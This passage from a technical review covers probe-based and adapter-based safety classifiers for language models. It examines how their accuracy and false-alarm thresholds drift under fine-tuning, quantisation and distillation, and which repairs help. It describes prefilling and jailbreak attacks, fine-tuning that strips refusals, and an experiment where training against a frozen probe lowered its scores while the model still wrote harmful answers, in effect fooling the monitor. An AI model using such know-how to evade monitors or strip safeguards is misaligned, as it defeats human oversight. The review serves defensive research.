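A classifier with an AUROC of 0.98 can still be very poor at detecting harmful prompts. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts score higher than every harmful prompt, and the other 98% score lower than every harmful prompt. A random harmful prompt then outscores a random harmless one 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. But to keep false alarms to 1% of harmless prompts, the developer must set the threshold within the scores of that top 2%. Every harmful prompt scores below that threshold, so the classifier detects none of them.

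Services that handle millions of harmless requests need a low false-alarm rate, because even 1% means 10,000 wrongly flagged requests in every million. Llorente-Saguer compared several classifiers at that rate on the same prompts:

| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
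| Llorente-Saguer's probe, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The AUROC scores differ by only 0.059, but the share of harmful prompts that go undetected ranges from 0.4% to almost 70%. The detection rates are rough estimates because there were only 750 harmless prompts. A 1% false-alarm rate means seven or eight harmless prompts flagged, so a few unusual prompts can move the threshold.

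Latent Guard does much worse than Llama Guard 3 in this comparison, although it did much better on persuasion jailbreaks. The requests here were plain English instructions, and guard models are trained on a lot of such text. The two results are compatible, but they give no general reason to prefer detecting harm from hidden states over detecting it from text.

A probe's detection rate also depends on which token it reads. Reading the last token of a chat-formatted prompt raised the average rate across the four chat models from 81.3% to 90.8%. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at that position, and it may have helped the probe because chat models usually refuse plain harmful requests. Some of that gain could disappear in a model that no longer refuses.

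### A probe and a trained defence under the same fine-tuning

*Any-Depth Alignment* provides the most direct comparison between a separate reader and trained-in safety. It starts with *prefilling*, an attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. A harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in recent models such as gpt-oss.

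The researchers found that a model often refuses partway through a harmful answer if the *assistant header*, the tokens that mark the start of its turn, appears again at that point. They think the header triggers refusals because safety training repeatedly pairs the two.

Their system uses the header to check answers as the model writes them. At regular intervals, such as every 25 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the header to it. In the *rethinking* version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the software stops the original answer if those tokens contain a refusal. In the *probe* version, a linear probe instead reads the hidden state of one header token and decides whether to stop the answer. For Gemma-2-9B, that token is the word "model", read at layer 23. If the check finds no problem, the software discards the copy and the answer continues.

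The team trained each probe once, on 600,000 hidden states sampled from harmful and harmless answers. Probes on the header classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly and consistently did better than probes on the last token of the answer. A check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because the model can reuse its earlier computations, whereas a guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer.

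The main trained-in alternative was *deep alignment*, from Qi, Panda and colleagues. It trains the model on harmful answers that switch to refusals at a random point in roughly the first hundred tokens. With 500 tokens of a harmful AdvBench answer already written, plain Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the time. Deep alignment raised this to 58.1% and rethinking to 90.8%, while the probe stopped every answer.

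The researchers then fine-tuned the models with LoRA and repeated the test with 100-token openings. On Gemma-2-9B, 50 steps of training on harmless Alpaca instructions cut deep alignment's refusal rate from 90% to 10%. The probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps. After adversarial fine-tuning on harmful answers, it stopped about 90% on Gemma-2 and close to 100% on Llama-2.

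Rethinking withstood fine-tuning better than deep alignment did, but less well than the probe. Both rethinking and the probe use the header, but rethinking also needs the model to write a refusal, which fine-tuning can train it not to do. The probe only needs the hidden state to indicate that the text is harmful. The probe stopped nearly all harmful answers even on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when given the header.

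This can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that hidden states just after a request cluster by refusal, because a probe trained on harm labels can detect a harmfulness signal even where refusal accounts for most of the variation. The two studies also looked at different text. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that harmful and harmless conversations overlapped in the hidden states at the very start of an answer and became easier to separate as the answer grew.

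### How far the comparison reaches

The probe's task was easier than that of a classifier that sees only a request, because in the 100-token test the context already contained a substantial piece of harmful text to detect. The result does not show that a probe reading only requests would survive fine-tuning equally well.

The training was also mild. LoRA at rank 32 with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ probably changes the hidden states less than full fine-tuning at a higher rate would. Deep alignment collapsed under the same conditions, so the comparison with it is fair in that respect. But the 99% figure may not hold under harsher training. The two models with reported results after adversarial fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B, are small by current standards.

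Deep alignment's fall from 90% to 10% was in a specific skill, breaking off a harmful answer partway through. Models learn this skill late and from a narrow kind of example, so they are likely to forget it quickly. Refusals of direct harmful requests can last longer, as they did when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on only 100 examples.

The choice of harmful text may have inflated the probe's results. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful answers in the probe's training data came from a jailbroken GPT model, which also wrote the openings for the prefill tests. The probe could have learned some of that model's style along with the harmful content. Tests with jailbreak prompts partly address this concern, because the target model wrote those answers itself. The probe cut the average success rate of four such attacks on Gemma-2 from over 50% to 2%.

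The adversarial data taught the model to produce harmful answers but did not specifically target the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe might choose data that also moved the hidden states across its threshold, and an attacker with the weights could run the model without the probe.

The largest gap in the evidence is the probe's false alarm rate after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the probe on Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. After fine-tuning, the team measured resistance to attacks but not how often the probe blocked harmless answers. The team could therefore have missed a general rise in the probe's scores, which would block more harmless answers without letting harmful ones through.

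## How a frozen safety classifier goes out of date

In several 2026 studies, researchers trained probes on one version of a model, froze them, changed the model, and tested the probes again on both harmful and harmless text. The harmfulness signal usually survived, but the frozen probes often became less accurate or raised far more false alarms.

### Losses after routine updates

Duan's June 2026 benchmark covers two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and twelve kinds of update. Five are forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The other seven involve fine-tuning. Three are LoRA runs, one each on general instructions, refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merge the LoRA matrices from those runs into the original weights. The last is QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on a quantised model.

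Duan trained linear probes for four properties at six layers, five times each on different subsets of the data. Each test compared a frozen probe's AUROC on the same prompts before and after an update. Some quantised versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 tests.

Quantisation did little damage. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of those tests, and no probe ended below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43.3% of tests, and 13.8% of the probes became unusable. Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights made almost no difference. QLoRA was the most damaging, with drops of at least 0.05 in 53.8% of tests.

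The damage also varied with the property. These figures combine all twelve updates:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Share that fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the prompt | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

A third of the tests used quantised models, so the last column understates the effect of fine-tuning. The published counts imply that at least half of the harmfulness tests and over four-fifths of the privacy tests run after fine-tuning had a drop of 0.05 or more.

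Fine-tuning aimed at privacy damaged the privacy probes most. That training changes how the model handles personal information, so it may alter the features the probes use. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller set of tests the privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 of AUROC under all three updates, whether the training concerned privacy or safety. Duan suggests that the privacy probes depend on a fine detail, whether otherwise similar text contains actual personal data, and that training can displace this detail more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness.

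The refusal-compliance probes were the most stable, even after training on refusals. Duan takes this to mean that retraining a behaviour need not spoil the probe for it. However, these probes learned to separate XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, so they measured a property of the prompt rather than whether the model would refuse it. Their stability is therefore weak evidence about probes for refusal itself.

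### Lost signal or moved signal

A frozen probe can fail because fine-tuning has erased the signal or because it has moved the signal somewhere the probe doesn't measure. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the tests. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen ones had lost. Retraining could not have recovered an erased signal, so most of the loss occurred because the signal had moved, at least in the typical case.

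*Realignment* can sometimes make the old probe work again without retraining it. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix $A$ that maps the new hidden states $h'$ back towards the old ones. The frozen probe then scores $Ah'$ instead of $h'$. Of 216 tests, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111.

A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard. Most did much better. The privacy probes, originally at 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, and the harmfulness probes also recovered fully. Performance got worse when Duan shuffled the pairs of hidden states before fitting the matrix, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's hidden states across the two models.

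Realignment was less reliable in *Fighting the drift: Probe transfer across post-training stages*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026 that Shire and Kim summarise. There, it closed much of the gap between a frozen probe and a refitted one, but it sometimes fell short and sometimes performed worse than the unchanged frozen probe.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing them on the updated model, including the kind of update, the layer, and how far apart the two classes were in the original hidden states. For types of update not in its training data, the predictor's ranking of losses had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the real losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. For models not in its training data, it barely beat the table. A developer with many probes could use such predictions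 to decide which to test first, but would still have to test them.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks texts, but a deployed probe has to make decisions at a threshold. Suppose its scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of $T = 2.33$ then flags 1% of them. If an update changes the mean to $\mu$ and the standard deviation to $\sigma$, the false-alarm rate becomes

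$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. With $\mu = 1$ and no change in spread, the probe flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If the harmless scores also spread out, so that $\sigma = 1.2$, the rate is 13.4%.

Shire and Kim's experiments, published in November 2026, show how often this happens with real models. Their 18 comparisons fall into two groups of nine. The first group mostly compared a base model with its chat version, and false alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second group mostly compared models that already had some chat training with updated versions of them. False alarms at least doubled in two of these comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

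The table gives some examples, all with a threshold originally set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 times | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 times | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 times | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
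| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

(The first column averages the ratio over many random splits of the prompts, so the Mistral figure differs slightly from 15.12% divided by 1.01%.)

After the first Mistral update, the probe caught twice as many harmful prompts, but it also flagged about 15% of harmless ones. A developer who tested it only on harmful prompts would miss these false positives. At another layer, a frozen probe flagged 48.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5.3%. After the later Mistral update, the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. AUROC hardly changed in either case, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes was out of date.

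Shire and Kim recommend checking the false-alarm rate directly or estimating it with the bell-curve formula. The estimate needs only a stored set of harmless prompts, scored again on the updated model. They tried it on probes at many layers, which gave 156 tests from the first group of updates. The estimate detected 91.8% of the cases in which false alarms had at least doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria. The estimate also correctly cleared 89.8% of the remaining cases.

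A threshold that flags more prompts is somewhat more stable. When the threshold originally flagged 5% of harmless prompts, false alarms at least doubled in five of the 18 comparisons, compared with ten when it flagged 1%. A likely reason is that, under the formula, raising every score by one standard deviation multiplies a 1% rate by about nine but a 5% rate by only about five.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral-7B base model with LoRA. After training on Alpaca, the false-alarm rate missed its target by a typical factor of about 1.5, averaged over layers. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it missed by a factor of roughly 5 to 10. They think the safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. The error was larger after 25 steps than after 100 or 400, so a short training run isn't necessarily safe. However, they ran each version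 only once, and a customer would normally start from a chat model rather than a base model.

*The base case*, another anonymous submission from October 2026, also found that rankings survived while thresholds drifted. The model's training before the update may matter a lot. Shire and Kim report that updates to a chat-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model did.

### Moving a probe to a distilled model

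Even large changes to a model can leave a probe's ranking mostly intact. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He applied them unchanged to each model's chat version and to a version *distilled* from DeepSeek-R1, meaning DeepSeek had trained it on 800,000 examples prepared with that stronger reasoning model.

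On XSTest, the probes' AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. But the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models.

This is partly a matter of geometry. If the direction separating the classes rotates by an angle $\theta$, a probe along the old direction still captures $\cos\theta$ of the gap between them. The 70-degree rotation in the earlier two-dimensional example leaves 34% of the gap, and a 30-degree rotation leaves 87%.

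The effect on AUROC is smaller still. If the two classes' scores form bell curves of equal width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, then $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. A new probe trained on the distilled Qwen2.5-14B model had an AUROC of 0.923, which corresponds to $d = 2.02$. After a rotation of 31.2 degrees, the frozen probe should have a $d$ of about 1.72 and an AUROC of 0.889. It scored 0.903, and the difference may be because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's scores.

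That frozen probe had scored 0.899 on the base model, so its performance does not seem to have dropped. But the two classes were easier to separate in the distilled model, and the frozen probe missed most of that improvement. In all eight transfers, a new probe scored higher than the frozen one, by 0.006 to 0.033.

The probes' default threshold again did worse than their ranking. Tsatsos tested the probes on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, that sound dangerous but are harmless. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A simple classifier that saw only the words came within 0.03 of one probe's AUROC on OR-Bench, so part of what survives the transfer is sensitivity to alarming language.

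Supervised fine-tuning seems to disturb probes more than preference training or reinforcement learning does. *Fighting the drift* found that most of a frozen probe's shortfall appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which came first. In Shire and Kim's tests on OLMo-2, the supervised stage multiplied false alarms by 5.9, while each of the two later stages raised them by about 5%. The supervised stage also changed the prompt format, so the training alone may not explain the difference. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their hidden states had barely changed. Customers' fine-tuning is often supervised, so it would be among the riskier kinds.

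### Training a model against a probe

None of these tests used the probe to train the model. Some researchers instead reward the model during training for hidden states that a probe scores as harmless. Wehner and Fritz (2025) warn in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with two models that rarely refuse: Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose refusals the researchers had removed. At each step, the model wrote answers to harmful and harmless prompts, and a probe scored the hidden state $h_t$ of every token $t$ in them. The researchers then updated a set of LoRA matrices to reduce

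$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\, 1 + z(h_t)\right) + \beta L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad z(h) = w \cdot h + b.$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, and a positive $z$ means the probe classifies the token as harmful. The first term falls to zero once every token scores −1 or less. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

A model's scores on a frozen probe can fall without the model becoming safer. Subtracting $c\,w/\lVert w \rVert^2$ from every hidden state lowers every score by $c$ but leaves harmful and harmless text as far apart as before. Something similar happened in the experiment, where the scores for both kinds of text fell together until the probe stopped flagging the harmful answers that the model was still writing.

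The researchers then tried either continuing to train the probe after every change to the model or fitting a new probe from scratch each time. Both methods used the same 1,500 labelled answers, processed by the current model. With either method, a uniform shift no longer helps much, because the probe's boundary moves with the hidden states. The updated probes eventually turned by as much as 90 degrees.

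The table gives scores from StrongREJECT, which rates how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request, from 0 to 1.

| Probe used in training | Mistral | Llama with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With continuously updated probes, at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals, so these low scores don't show that the models learned to refuse. When asked for a bomb tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for a dish it called a "bomb". Many other answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text, although both models kept at least 95% of their average score on general benchmarks.

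The harmfulness signal also survived this training. New linear probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on the models trained with continuously updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same contrast between frozen and updated probes. These runs made at most 50 updates to the model, so longer optimisation might still hide the signal.

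After this training, the model no longer has the probe and relies only on trained-in safety, which proved very fragile. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The StrongREJECT score of one probe-trained version rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that the new training overrode a small LoRA update to a model that otherwise complied with harmful requests. This fits the evidence that models tend to revert to their earlier behaviour.

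### Why some probes seem to survive almost perfectly

The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, but many of Duan's harmfulness probes clearly deteriorated. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differed in several ways.

*Any-Depth Alignment* does not report a false-alarm rate after fine-tuning. False alarms at least doubled in ten of Shire and Kim's comparisons, and in all ten the share of harmful prompts caught also rose. A high catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier still works after fine-tuning.

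That probe also had an easier task than Duan's because it could read a hundred tokens of a harmful answer. Such text probably scores well above the threshold, so its score can fall a long way before the probe misses it. The training was also gentler, with a learning rate one-twentieth of the one Shire and Kim used for LoRA.

Duan's results include probes at six fixed layers, some of which a developer would never choose. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each model before the update. At that layer, AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, but at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106. Duan's overall failure rates may therefore overstate how much ranking ability a probe loses at a carefully chosen layer.

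The token that a probe reads may also matter. Duan used the last token of the prompt, just before the answer starts. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the request, and Shire and Kim averaged the whole prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that a base model's probes for a text's authorship carried over well at the tokens of the text but less well at the position where the answer forms. Probes for harmfulness may behave the same way. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token in their second group of updates, one probe's AUROC fell by 0.048, although they also chose the layers again. Latent Guard's claim to robustness also relies on a signal at the end of the request, before the assistant's turn begins.

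No study has varied these factors one at a time. The median AUROC loss was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's LoRA runs, compared with 0.037 in Duan's, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference. The choice of test set doesn't settle the question, because results on XSTest also vary. Duan's probes were stable on it, but Shire and Kim cite a study by Bakker and Louizos in which probes lost an average of 5 to 10 points on XSTest after fine-tuning on refusals.

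### What a repair needs

Each repair needs different data and fixes a different part of the problem.

| Repair | Data | Access | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | About 1,000 harmless prompts | Hidden states of the new model | The false-alarm rate |
| Realign the hidden states | Unlabelled prompts | Hidden states of both models on the same prompts | Usually the ranking |
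| Refit the probe | Hundreds to thousands of labelled prompts | Hidden states of the new model | The ranking, but it needs a new threshold |

The simplest fix is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts on each updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. The false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in the first group, but the apparent gains in detection disappeared. After the update, the Mistral probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts with the old threshold but only 35.1% with the new one, slightly fewer than before the update.

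A developer who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the realignment matrix. With one, the false-alarm rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. With the other, it missed by that much in 13 of 27 cases.

Refitting the probe requires labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A developer who kept the original training set can reuse it, because the labels describe the prompts and stay valid when the model changes. The developer runs the prompts through the new model and fits the probe again. Tsatsos used 450 labelled prompts, Duan used up to 700 for each property, and Shire and Kim used 3,200.

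Labelled harmful prompts are useful even when the probe doesn't need refitting, because harmless prompts alone can't show that the probe has started to miss harmful ones. Shire and Kim simulated hostile updates that made the probe miss one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, neither the AUROC rule nor the false-alarm estimate detected the loss in three of five runs. A private test set with 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category revealed it each time.

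The stored harmless prompts need protection too. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that the probe scored very highly, the new threshold was higher than almost every score, and the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

None of these repairs change the host model's weights, whereas restoring lost refusals usually means training the model again. The repairs require access to the model's hidden states, which a customer who can only send text doesn't have. The provider has that access but may lack suitable prompts. *The base case* found that resetting a threshold works only if the harmless prompts come from the same population as those used to validate it. For a medical assistant, these would be ordinary medical questions, which the customer is more likely to have than the provider.

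## Attaching safety adapters, experts and guard models to a fine-tuned model

A safety component, whether a probe or something larger, *survives* if it is in place while someone fine-tunes the host model and still works afterwards without changes. A probe that the developer replaces with a refitted one has not survived, even if the new one works as well. A developer can also *reattach* a stored copy of a component to the fine-tuned model, or *regenerate* the component by making a new version to fit each fine-tuned model. Unlike survival, reattachment and regeneration only help if someone notices that the model has changed and acts on it.

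### Adapters that read the host's hidden states

A guard model has to read the whole conversation even though the host model has already processed it. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks, called adapters, that avoid this duplication by taking the host's hidden states as input. The adapters run beside the host and send nothing back into its layers, and training changes only their own parameters, so the host's weights and hidden states stay unchanged. A developer can switch the adapter off and use the original model.

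Some of these adapters are classifiers. The simplest is a linear probe on one layer. The most complex, a *ladder* adapter, is a scaled-down copy of the host. It has 25 million parameters and reads the host's hidden states at every layer. Krishna and colleagues compared both with separate guard models, using Qwen2.5-7B as the host. The table gives AUROC on four tasks.

| Classifier | Extra computation | Hate speech | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers | Errors in summaries |
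|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard, 25 million parameters | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Ladder adapter | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The ladder adapter did about as well as a guard 280 times its size. Its small lead on unsafe requests and answers may not mean much, since the researchers say they may not have found the best training settings for the large guard.

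Other adapters change the host's answers. They produce their own logits, and the system mixes these with the host's:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left[\lambda z_{\text{host}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{adapter}}\right].$$

With $\lambda = 1$, only the host's scores determine each token, and with $\lambda = 0$, only the adapter's do. Suppose that, for a harmful request, the host scores "Sure" at 4 and "Sorry" at 1, while the adapter scores "Sure" at 0 and "Sorry" at 5. With equal weights ($\lambda = 0.5$), "Sure" gets 2 and "Sorry" gets 3, so the answer begins with "Sorry".

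The tests of this kind of adapter used Zephyr-7B, a chat model with no explicit safety training. Ordinary safety training with LoRA cut the model's score on StrongREJECT, which measures harmful help, by 93%. But the model kept only 90% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following. Mixing a small adapter into every answer cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45%, with a similar loss on MT-Bench. The best system used the adapter only when a classifier judged a request unsafe. It matched the 93% reduction, kept 98% of the MT-Bench score and added less than 2% more computation.

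Krishna and colleagues did not fine-tune either host model after training its adapters, so they did not test whether the adapters would survive it. A developer can retrain the adapters without changing the host, but retraining the host changes the adapters' inputs. The linear version is an ordinary probe, so the drift that Duan and Shire and Kim measured is directly relevant to it. It is unknown how well a ladder adapter would work after such drift.

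Mixing logits adds another weakness, because fine-tuning can raise the host's scores enough to outweigh the adapter's. If fine-tuning raised the host's score for "Sure" from 4 to 8, mixing with equal weights would give "Sure" a score of 4 and the competing token a score of 3. The answer would then begin with "Sure" even though the adapter's scores hadn't changed. The best system avoided this by setting $\lambda$ to 0 for flagged requests, but it still relied on the classifier to flag them.

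### Safety experts with a frozen router

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, did test a safety component that stayed in the model during fine-tuning. They start with a finished chat model, train a linear probe at every layer, and pick the three layers where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to separate. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are layers 13, 17 and 18. To each one they add three copies of the layer's feed-forward module, called *safety experts*, and a *router*. The router is a small matrix $W_r$ that takes the hidden state $h$ and scores the four modules:

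$$S = \text{softmax}(hW_r).$$

The two modules with the highest scores process the token, and the layer outputs their average, weighted by score.

Training has two stages. The researchers first switch off the original module and train the safety experts and the router on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. They then freeze all the modules and train only the router, on the same requests plus 915 harmless ones. The loss in this stage includes the term

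$$-\left[y \log p_{\text{safety}} + (1-y)\log p_{\text{general}}\right],$$

where $p_{\text{safety}}$ is the safety experts' combined score, $p_{\text{general}}$ is the original module's score, and $y$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The router thus becomes a classifier, but no program outside the weights enforces its verdict. The new parts add about 20% to the model's parameters and 7% to its computation.

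In a fine-tuning test described in an appendix, Sun and colleagues trained the Llama model on a mix of school maths problems and harmful examples in a ratio of nine to one. They updated only the original weights and kept the safety experts and router frozen. For comparison, they used this mix to fine-tune a model that had received ordinary safety training on the same 1,915 examples. The table shows how many jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak drew an answer with the worst possible harm score.

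| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 22.4% | 66.4% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| UpSafe°C | 9.2% | 23.2% | 70.1% | 90.6% |
| UpSafe°C, with Llama Guard 3 screening the training data | 9.2% | 17.0% | 70.1% | 90.8% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a separate component and trained-in safety under the same fine-tuning. Attack success rose by 14 points with UpSafe°C and by 44 with ordinary safety training. UpSafe°C also learned the maths slightly better, so learning less does not explain its smaller increase in attack success.

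The researchers tested the whole system with the router frozen, but they did not report how the router scored harmful requests after fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how well it held up. Its inputs come from earlier layers, which the training had changed. The 14-point rise could mean that the router sent fewer harmful requests to the safety experts, or that later layers overrode the experts' output. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) found this routing problem in models that already use experts. Both harmful and benign fine-tuning changed how those models routed harmful requests, which made their safety-critical experts less active.

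The comparison has other gaps. UpSafe°C started out safer and had 1.6 billion extra parameters. No run left the experts and router unfrozen, so the benefit of freezing them is unknown. The test also covered only one model, one dataset and one set of jailbreak prompts.

Sun and colleagues did not measure false refusals after fine-tuning either. Before fine-tuning, the Llama version answered 94.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, about the same as the original model. A version built on Qwen2.5-7B answered 82.0%, down from 96.4% for the original Qwen model.

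### Reattaching a stored correction

A developer can also keep the safety component out of the fine-tuning and add it afterwards. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did this with the simplest part of a model's alignment, the part that a linear adjustment to the choice of next token can reproduce. They ran the Llama-2-7B base model and its chat version on the same text and fitted a matrix $W$ so that

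$$l_{\text{chat}} - l_{\text{base}} \approx W \cdot \text{topk}(l_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $l$ is a model's logits, and $\text{topk}$ keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. Adding the matrix's output to a model's logits shifts its word choices towards the chat model's.

The researchers chose logits as the input because the hidden states of the base model and a fine-tuned chat model probably differ. Drift in the hidden states therefore doesn't affect the matrix directly, though fine-tuning can still change the logits. The matrix can also work on a model of a different size with the same vocabulary. The matrix from the 7B models cut the Llama-2-13B base model's rate of harmful answers from 80% to 0%.

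Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the examples that teach a model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. The rate of harmful responses to 100 AdvBench prompts rose from 0% to 96%. Reattaching the matrix lowered it to 8%, while the MMLU score fell only from 46.6% to 45.6%. They describe this as recovering 88% of the alignment effects, although the drop of 88 percentage points is 92% of the rise. After milder training on Alpaca, reattachment lowered the harmful response rate from 20% to 5%.

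Such a simple component probably recovers so much because refusal depends mostly on an answer's first few tokens, where a linear adjustment almost closed the gap between the base and chat models. But the researchers fitted the adjustments on other AdvBench questions, which made the test easier. They also did not check whether the repaired model refused harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues' SafeGene adapter instead stores safety in LoRA matrices, which they train on a degraded copy of a safe model. They train the matrices to produce safe answers to harmful requests and to match the original model's token probabilities, with a further loss term to preserve ordinary answers to harmless requests. They then keep the matrices only in layers with larger activations on harmful text than on harmless text. Keeping 70% of the matrices worked best.

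When the researchers attach the matrices to a fine-tuned model, they add $\alpha_\ell \Delta W_\ell$ to each selected layer $\ell$. They keep the stored update $\Delta W_\ell$ fixed and adjust the multiplier $\alpha_\ell$, which starts at 1, using a small set of safety examples from the new domain.

Across the five models and four tasks, SafeGene lowered the average attack success rate after fine-tuning from 39.9% to 28.4%. The original models averaged 32.2%. The reduction ranged from 4.4 percentage points on Llama-3-8B to 21.5 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Task accuracy stayed at 90.1%. The next table compares SafeGene with other methods on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four tasks and two sets of harmful requests. SafeMERGE combines the fine-tuned model with a separately trained safety adapter in selected layers.

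| Method | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.5% | 90.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 40.6% | 90.6% |
| SafeMERGE | 37.8% | 90.8% |
| SaLoRA | 36.8% | 90.9% |
| SafeGene | 33.8% | 91.0% |

Almost all the benefit came from reattaching the stored matrices, which were fixed and had not been trained with the fine-tuned model. On BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts, the matrices alone cut Qwen2.5-7B's average rate from 49.6% to 36.0%, and adjusting the multipliers lowered it further to 34.6%.

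The size of SafeGene's measured benefit depends on the judge. Under the main judge, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate was 42.9% without SafeGene and 32.5% with it. A second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, graded a sample of 2,400 answers and counted 80 successful attacks without SafeGene and 11 with it. Both judges' results show an improvement, but their attack success rates for the fine-tuned models differ more than tenfold.

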